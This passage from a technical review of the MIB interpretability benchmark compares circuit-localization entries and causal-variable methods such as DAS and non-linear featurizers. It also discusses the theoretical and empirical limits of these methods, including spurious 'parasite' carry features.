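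On the leaderboard, the counterfactual version did very well on GPT-2, with a CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02. It did poorly on Qwen, with a CPR of 0.35 on IOI and 0.45 on MCQA, compared with 0.28 and 0.27 for random scores. The version that deletes messages did slightly better on Qwen (0.42 and 0.47) but much worse on GPT-2 (0.72). The team suspects that the search found too few edges in Qwen, which has more layers and thus many more paths, and that a lower threshold would help. Lowering the threshold would also require more compute.

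### The three entries side by side

This table covers the three pairs that all the teams entered. It uses the private-test baseline from Mondorf and colleagues, again with CMD first and CPR second:

| Entry | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, MCQA | Pairs covered (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.73 | 0.05 / 1.15 | |
| LMU Munich, hybrid | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 | 3 |
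| Technion, edge selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 | 9 |
| Milan, IPE with counterfactuals | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | 0.54 / 0.45 | 3 |

The baseline scores in the findings paper match public-test figures. Mondorf and colleagues confirm this for EAP-IG-inputs, listing its CPR scores from the findings paper (1.85, 1.63 and 1.16) as public-test results. Against the private-test baseline, the hybrid's average gain in CPR falls from 0.29 to 0.24, and the Technion entry no longer beats EAP-IG-inputs on any of the three pairs by either metric. The findings paper shows the Technion entry with a higher CPR than the baseline on five of its six other pairs, but those comparisons probably also compare private-test entries with public-test baselines.

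The findings paper also seems to list IPE's CMD score of 0.54 in the wrong place. Its table puts the score under arithmetic on Llama, a combination that Brunello and colleagues did not run. They report 0.54 for Qwen on MCQA, and the organisers' CPR table lists their third score under MCQA.

IPE's results on Qwen contradict Arad and colleagues' claim that all submissions matched or beat even the strongest baselines. Their other conclusion, that there is no clear winner and the best method depends on the metric, is better supported. The hybrid leads on CPR in all three shared settings, but no entry clearly beats EAP-IG-inputs on CMD.

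The organisers did not measure compute, and they caution that a missing score may reflect a lack of memory, time or access to GPUs rather than a method that needs a lot of compute. The methods probably differ a lot in how much compute they need. Ten bootstrap samples require ten runs of EAP-IG, and the hybrid needs three attribution methods, 1,000 training steps and a search over settings. Nikankin and colleagues say their own experiments covered only some of the models and tasks because ILP scales poorly with the number of edges.

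### Later methods on the same benchmark

A method that needs less compute soon scored higher than the hybrid on CPR. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* presents GIM, which keeps the EAP formula and changes only how gradients flow backwards. GIM mainly corrects for redundancy in attention. An attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the positions in the text. If it puts half on each of two positions that hold the same information, weakening one shifts weight to the other and the output stays the same. The gradient is then close to zero, even though the two positions together matter a great deal.

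GIM computes the gradient as if the head had spread its attention more evenly, so these effects cancel less completely. It also treats the scaling factor in layer normalization as a constant, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Suppose the model multiplies an input of 3 by 4 and by 5, then multiplies the two results to get 180. Removing the input would lower the product by 180, but without the halving, the estimated effect would be 360.

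On the public test set, GIM's CPR on the three shared pairs is 2.24, 2.02 and 2.47, compared with 2.23, 1.83 and 1.22 for the hybrid. GIM's average CPR over all eleven pairs is 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs. GIM needs about as much compute as plain EAP. On CMD, it is only comparable to EAP-IG.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests another gradient method, RelP, on MIB's Llama settings. It reports only CMD and compares RelP with the original baselines, so it does not show how RelP would rank against the contest entries.

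By September 2026, a method called MAttr had taken first place on the official leaderboard. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 5.6 on the hidden test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Like edge pruning, MAttr learns a mask by gradient descent, but it trains for all circuit sizes at once. At each step it draws a random budget k and adds the same constant to every component's score so that the resulting mask values, each between 0 and 1, sum to k. It then partly patches each component according to its mask value and adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. Training produces a single ranking of components, from which one can take a circuit of any size.

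Arora and colleagues also tested node pruning, which is closely related to edge pruning. When they trained it for one fixed circuit size, it scored well on CPR but did worse than a simple gradient method at finding small circuits that still gave the right answer. The LMU team also trained its masks for a fixed size, which may explain part of its gain in CPR.

MAttr's lead comes largely from overshooting. Its average of 5.6 means that typical circuits prefer the right answer several times as strongly as the full model does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took the node-level circuits that MAttr's developers had released and scored them on twelve pairs, counting addition and subtraction separately. The values of 1 − CMD summed to 1.0, which implies an average CMD of about 0.92, worse than the roughly 0.72 that random edge scores get. MAttr's circuits recover the behaviour at small sizes, so they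 are far from random, but they reproduce the full model poorly.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method, JuntaLearner, had CMD scores that summed to 9.1 on the same pairs, an average of about 0.24, after a single run without tuning. It patches whole sets of components together, learns which sets damage the task most, and shrinks the sets as training proceeds. MAttr, by contrast, patches everything outside the circuit, as MIB does when it measures faithfulness. MAttr kept its lead on CPR, but JuntaLearner's circuits did better at disabling the task when the circuit itself was patched, with little damage to other tasks. JuntaLearner's average CMD is still much worse than the 0.07 that the 2025 baseline, EAP-IG-inputs, averages with edge-level circuits.

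## The causal variable track: scoring, submissions and the dispute over non-linear methods

A circuit identifies the components that take part in a task, but not the information they pass on. Participants in the causal variable track look for that information in the model's hidden vectors.

### Swapping a single variable

Models usually spread a concept over many of the numbers in a hidden vector, and each number takes part in several concepts. A submission therefore supplies a featurizer F, which converts the hidden vector into new coordinates, along with its inverse F⁻¹ and a list of the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable. The test is an interchange intervention:

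1. Run the model on the original prompt, called the base, and apply F to the hidden vector.
2. Do the same with the counterfactual prompt.
3. Overwrite the listed coordinates of the base with those of the counterfactual.
4. Apply F⁻¹, put the resulting vector back into the run on the base prompt, and let the model finish.

Suppose a hidden vector has only two numbers and the featurizer computes their sum and their difference. The base vector (3, 1) becomes (4, 2), and the counterfactual vector (1, 5) becomes (6, −4). If the difference holds the variable, replacing the base's difference with the counterfactual's gives (4, −4), which the inverse featurizer converts into (0, 4). Both numbers in the hidden vector have changed, but their sum is still 4.

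Mueller and colleagues illustrate the scoring with the base 17 + 25 and the counterfactual 30 + 47. The hypothesised algorithm adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if necessary, and adds the tens digits. The carry is 1 in the base and 0 in the counterfactual. With the carry set to 0, the algorithm gets 1 + 2 = 3 tens and keeps the ones digit 2, so its answer changes from 42 to 32. The pair counts as a success if the model also answers 32 after the swap. An answer of 77 would mean the swap had brought over the whole second problem. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model and the algorithm agree. The benchmark leaves out pairs if the model gets either prompt wrong without intervention.

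Half of the addition pairs are random. In the other half, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, the carry changes but the tens digits stay the same. A method that changes nothing would score about 25%, because the carry is the same in half of the random pairs. Copying the entire hidden vector could score about 50% if the non-random pairs all resemble this published example, where the answer to 11 + 71 is 82, which is also what 17 + 75 gives without the carry. An accuracy of 50% is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the carry.

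For MCQA, the hypothesised algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base has options A to D and the answer is D, while the counterfactual has options P to S and the answer is Q. Replacing the base's position with the counterfactual's should make the model answer B, the base's second letter. Replacing the answer letter instead should make it answer Q.

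On RAVEL, if the base prompt is "Paris is on the continent of" and the counterfactual prompt mentions Tokyo, swapping the continent should change the answer to Asia, but swapping the country or the language should leave it as Europe. The benchmark balances the two kinds of test, so a method that changes nothing gets about half right.

### DAS and the other baselines

Mueller and colleagues compared five ways of choosing features:

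- The full vector baseline swaps the entire hidden vector.
- Desiderata-based masking keeps the raw dimensions of the vector and learns which of them to swap.
- A second version of masking works on principal components, the directions along which the hidden vectors vary most.
- A third version uses features from publicly available sparse autoencoders. These are networks that re-express a hidden vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set.
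- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the features themselves. It starts with random directions at right angles to one another and adjusts them by gradient descent until swapping them makes the model answer as the algorithm predicts.

For most tasks, the researchers tried a few word positions in every layer and kept the best one per layer. The main score is the average over layers. This rewards methods that find a variable in many places, and even a perfect method can score well below 100% if the variable exists in only some layers. These are the average accuracies for Llama, in per cent, as Arad and colleagues report them:

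| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Carry | MCQA letter | MCQA position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 | 94 | 77 |
| Mask, raw dimensions | 68 | 53 | 58 | 47 | 86 | 66 |
| Mask, autoencoder features | 64 | 50 | 55 | 38 | 80 | 58 |
| Mask, principal components | 62 | 48 | 53 | 37 | 65 | 53 |
| Full vector | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 | 77 | 46 |

DAS was the best method overall in spring 2025. Mueller and colleagues were not surprised, because only DAS uses the hypothesised algorithm to build its features. The masks use it only to choose among existing features.

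The result for sparse autoencoders was more disappointing, since many researchers had hoped that the autoencoders' features would correspond to the concepts a model uses. In the findings table, these features have a lower average score than raw dimensions in all twelve comparisons across Gemma and Llama. This is evidence against using existing autoencoders to find a variable the researcher has already specified, but the comparisons did not test whether autoencoders help people discover concepts nobody had thought of.

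The carry was the hardest variable. Gemma's scores were at chance, and Llama's best layer reached only 65% with DAS. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that linear methods cannot separate. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, while Llama treats a two-digit number as one unit. Mueller and colleagues predicted that beating the baselines would take "genuine progress".

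### Two changes to DAS

Hirlimann's team submitted two extensions of DAS. This account of them rests on the findings paper by Arad and colleagues.

The first entry adds a small neural network at the stage where DAS mixes the features of the two prompts:

h = GELU(W₁x)

x̂ = tanh(W₂h)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, and tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The team used this network only during training. The second entry, which the findings paper calls orthogonal, keeps only the tanh.

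The team submitted results for Llama and Qwen but none for Gemma, and nothing for IOI or ARC. These are the averages over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Variable and model | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Llama | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country, Llama | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language, Llama | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry, Llama | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | none |
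| MCQA letter, Llama | 94 (100) | none | 95 (100) |
| MCQA position, Llama | 77 (91) | none | 81 (94) |
| MCQA letter, Qwen | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
| MCQA position, Qwen | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |

Arad and colleagues write that both methods achieve significant gains over DAS across tasks and models. This is true of RAVEL on Llama, where the gains are 8 to 12 points and the standard error of each score is roughly 1.5 points, given about 1,000 test examples. On the country variable, doing nothing already scores about 50%, so the improvement is larger than it looks. DAS scored 8 points above that level, and the tanh version scored 20 points above it.

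The other results do not support the statement. On MCQA the gains are 0 to 4 points, with 50 private examples, and on the carry there is no gain. The findings paper reports no significance test.

Some of the improvement may also come from tuning. Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively for the best training settings for any baseline, and the DAS scores changed between the April preprint and the findings paper. On RAVEL with Llama, they rose from 69, 54 and 60 to 75, 58 and 63. For the MCQA letter on Llama, DAS rose from 90 to 94, matching the largest gain either entry achieved on MCQA.

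The small network seems to add little over the tanh version, which scores within a point of it on RAVEL and one point higher on the MCQA letter with Qwen. Arad and colleagues call the network the best-performing method, but its only clear lead over the tanh version is 3 points on the MCQA position with Qwen.

### Why a powerful featurizer proves little

A flexible enough featurizer can achieve a high score by creating the variable instead of finding it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, without limits on the featurizer, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

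- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different hidden vectors in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- In every layer, some hidden vector exists for each possible output that makes the network produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the variables of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

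Together, these assumptions allow the featurizer to act as a lookup table. The hidden vectors for 17 + 25 and 30 + 47 uniquely identify the two problems. After the swap, the coordinates form a combination that no ordinary prompt produces, so the inverse featurizer can map it to any hidden vector, including one that makes the model answer 32, whether or not the model ever computes a carry. The second and third assumptions may fail in some networks, but Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if rounding is ignored.

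The proof does not show that training would find such a featurizer, so the researchers also ran experiments comparing rotations, which DAS uses, with reversible neural networks of increasing size. For a small network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike in the same way, rotations found the intermediate comparisons in early layers but did much worse in the third. The non-linear featurizers scored almost perfectly in every layer. They also exceeded 80% on a network with random weights.

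In the IOI experiments, the hypothesised variable was the order of the names in the sentence, and the models came from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The non-linear featurizer reached 100% accuracy on models of every size with random weights, even though such models cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn IOI only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer featurizer scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task.

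However, all the featurizers stayed near 50% when the variable was an exact copy of the first object in the comparison task, probably because even the non-linear ones were too small. When the IOI training and test sentences used different names, accuracy on the test sentences was low. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation to new inputs should be central to this kind of analysis. MIB's private IOI set has new names and would be a useful test of such generalisation, but the only team in the track did not enter IOI.

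### Does the objection apply to the contest entries?

Arad and colleagues cite this work as a reason for caution about the non-linear entry and ask for further checks that its features are variables the model uses. But they also say that the organisers test the featurizer without the extra network. The featurizer should then be a rotation, as in ordinary DAS. A rotation cannot act as a lookup table for arbitrary pairs of prompts, so the theorem about unlimited featurizers does not explain the scores.

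The same holds for the tanh version, even if the tanh stays in place during the test. The tanh acts on each coordinate separately, so swapping a coordinate after the tanh and then undoing the tanh gives the same hidden vector as swapping the coordinate before it. The tanh could make the test more flexible only if the inverse featurizer failed to undo it properly.

On this reading, the contest showed that a change to the training procedure can produce a better rotation. It did not show that non-linear featurizers work better, although the findings paper concludes that they do. The network is not used in the test, so it cannot blend features there, which is how Arad and colleagues suggest it helps. The tanh probably helps by limiting extreme values during training, which would also explain why it does as well as the full network on RAVEL.

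The carry result fits this explanation. A much more flexible featurizer should also have been able to produce the right answers for the carry, but the tanh version did no better than DAS. The version with the network would have been a stronger test, but the team submitted no carry score for it.

### Generalisation as the answer

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but dispute what follows from it. Atticus Geiger was first author of the paper that introduced DAS and a lead author of MIB. They compare the theorem to an old philosophical argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system performs every computation.

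They accept that a network can be said to implement an algorithm even if the featurizer is very complicated, because the intervention does let the experimenter control the network's output. But they think such a match may not explain much, because a good explanation should predict what the network will do with inputs the researcher has not tried. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by first judging whether each pair is the same, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A featurizer that works only on its training examples gives the researcher no basis for such predictions.

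This gives Geiger and colleagues a limited defence of linear methods. Features close to the way a network normally works are more likely to carry over to new inputs, and Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's success on altered versions of a task, such as one that changed the currency in a question about whether a price lies between two numbers. They also say that nobody has yet found a causal variable that is stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. But they do not treat linearity as a rule, and expect the right restrictions to differ between systems and tasks.

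Their position is close to that of Sutter and colleagues, who also emphasise generalisation and recommend choosing the featurizer case by case. The two groups still disagree mainly about whether a match that fails to generalise counts as an implementation. A more practical problem for a contest about localization is that agreement under interventions does not by itself determine where in the network a variable is represented, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

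### A false carry variable from a linear map

Restricting featurizers to linear maps does not solve the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a spurious carry variable in Llama-3.1 8B on the benchmark's own addition task. Their method combines two directions in the hidden vector that the model itself need not connect. One separates prompts with a carry from prompts without one, and the other changes the model's answer when an experimenter shifts the vector along it.

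Suppose the number p is 1 for prompts with a carry and −1 for the rest, but later layers ignore it. A second number, q, is normally 0. If q falls below −1.5 the answer drops by 10, and if it rises above 1.5 the answer goes up by 10. Now take the featurizer

z₁ = p, z₂ = q − p

whose inverse is p = z₁, q = z₂ + z₁. For 17 + 25, p is 1 and q is 0, so the coordinates are (1, −1). Replacing z₁ with the value from 30 + 47 gives (−1, −1), and the inverse then gives q = −2. The answer falls from 42 to 32, exactly as the carry algorithm predicts, although the model never used p.

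A rotation can also link the two numbers, but it cannot amplify the effect. In this example, swapping one rotated coordinate changes q by at most 1, which is not enough. *Parasite Features* proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two directions are clear enough and the groups of prompts are far enough apart. It proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, so the problem can also affect ordinary DAS.

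The researchers rotated Llama's hidden vector and then applied a general linear map to just two of the coordinates. This let them control the carry, which rotations alone could not do reliably. They then moved prompts to different points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the answers. Prompts with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but moving along the other diagonal was what changed the answer by 10. They also tested a feature that the model plausibly does use, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. There, the prompts already lay in the regions that produced the matching verb.

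As a further check, the researchers removed the two dimensions from the hidden vector. Llama's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence that the model does not depend on the supposed carry variable, but it is not conclusive, because other components can sometimes compensate for a missing one and the drop was slightly larger than random removal usually causes.

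This result undermines the prediction that a better carry score would require real progress. It also suggests that the contest could have removed the located features as a control, to see whether the model got worse at the task. Another control is to train the same featurizer to produce an arbitrary pairing of inputs and outputs. In 2024, researchers who did this with DAS on Pythia models found that DAS could learn such pairings, and that correcting for this reduced its lead over simpler methods.
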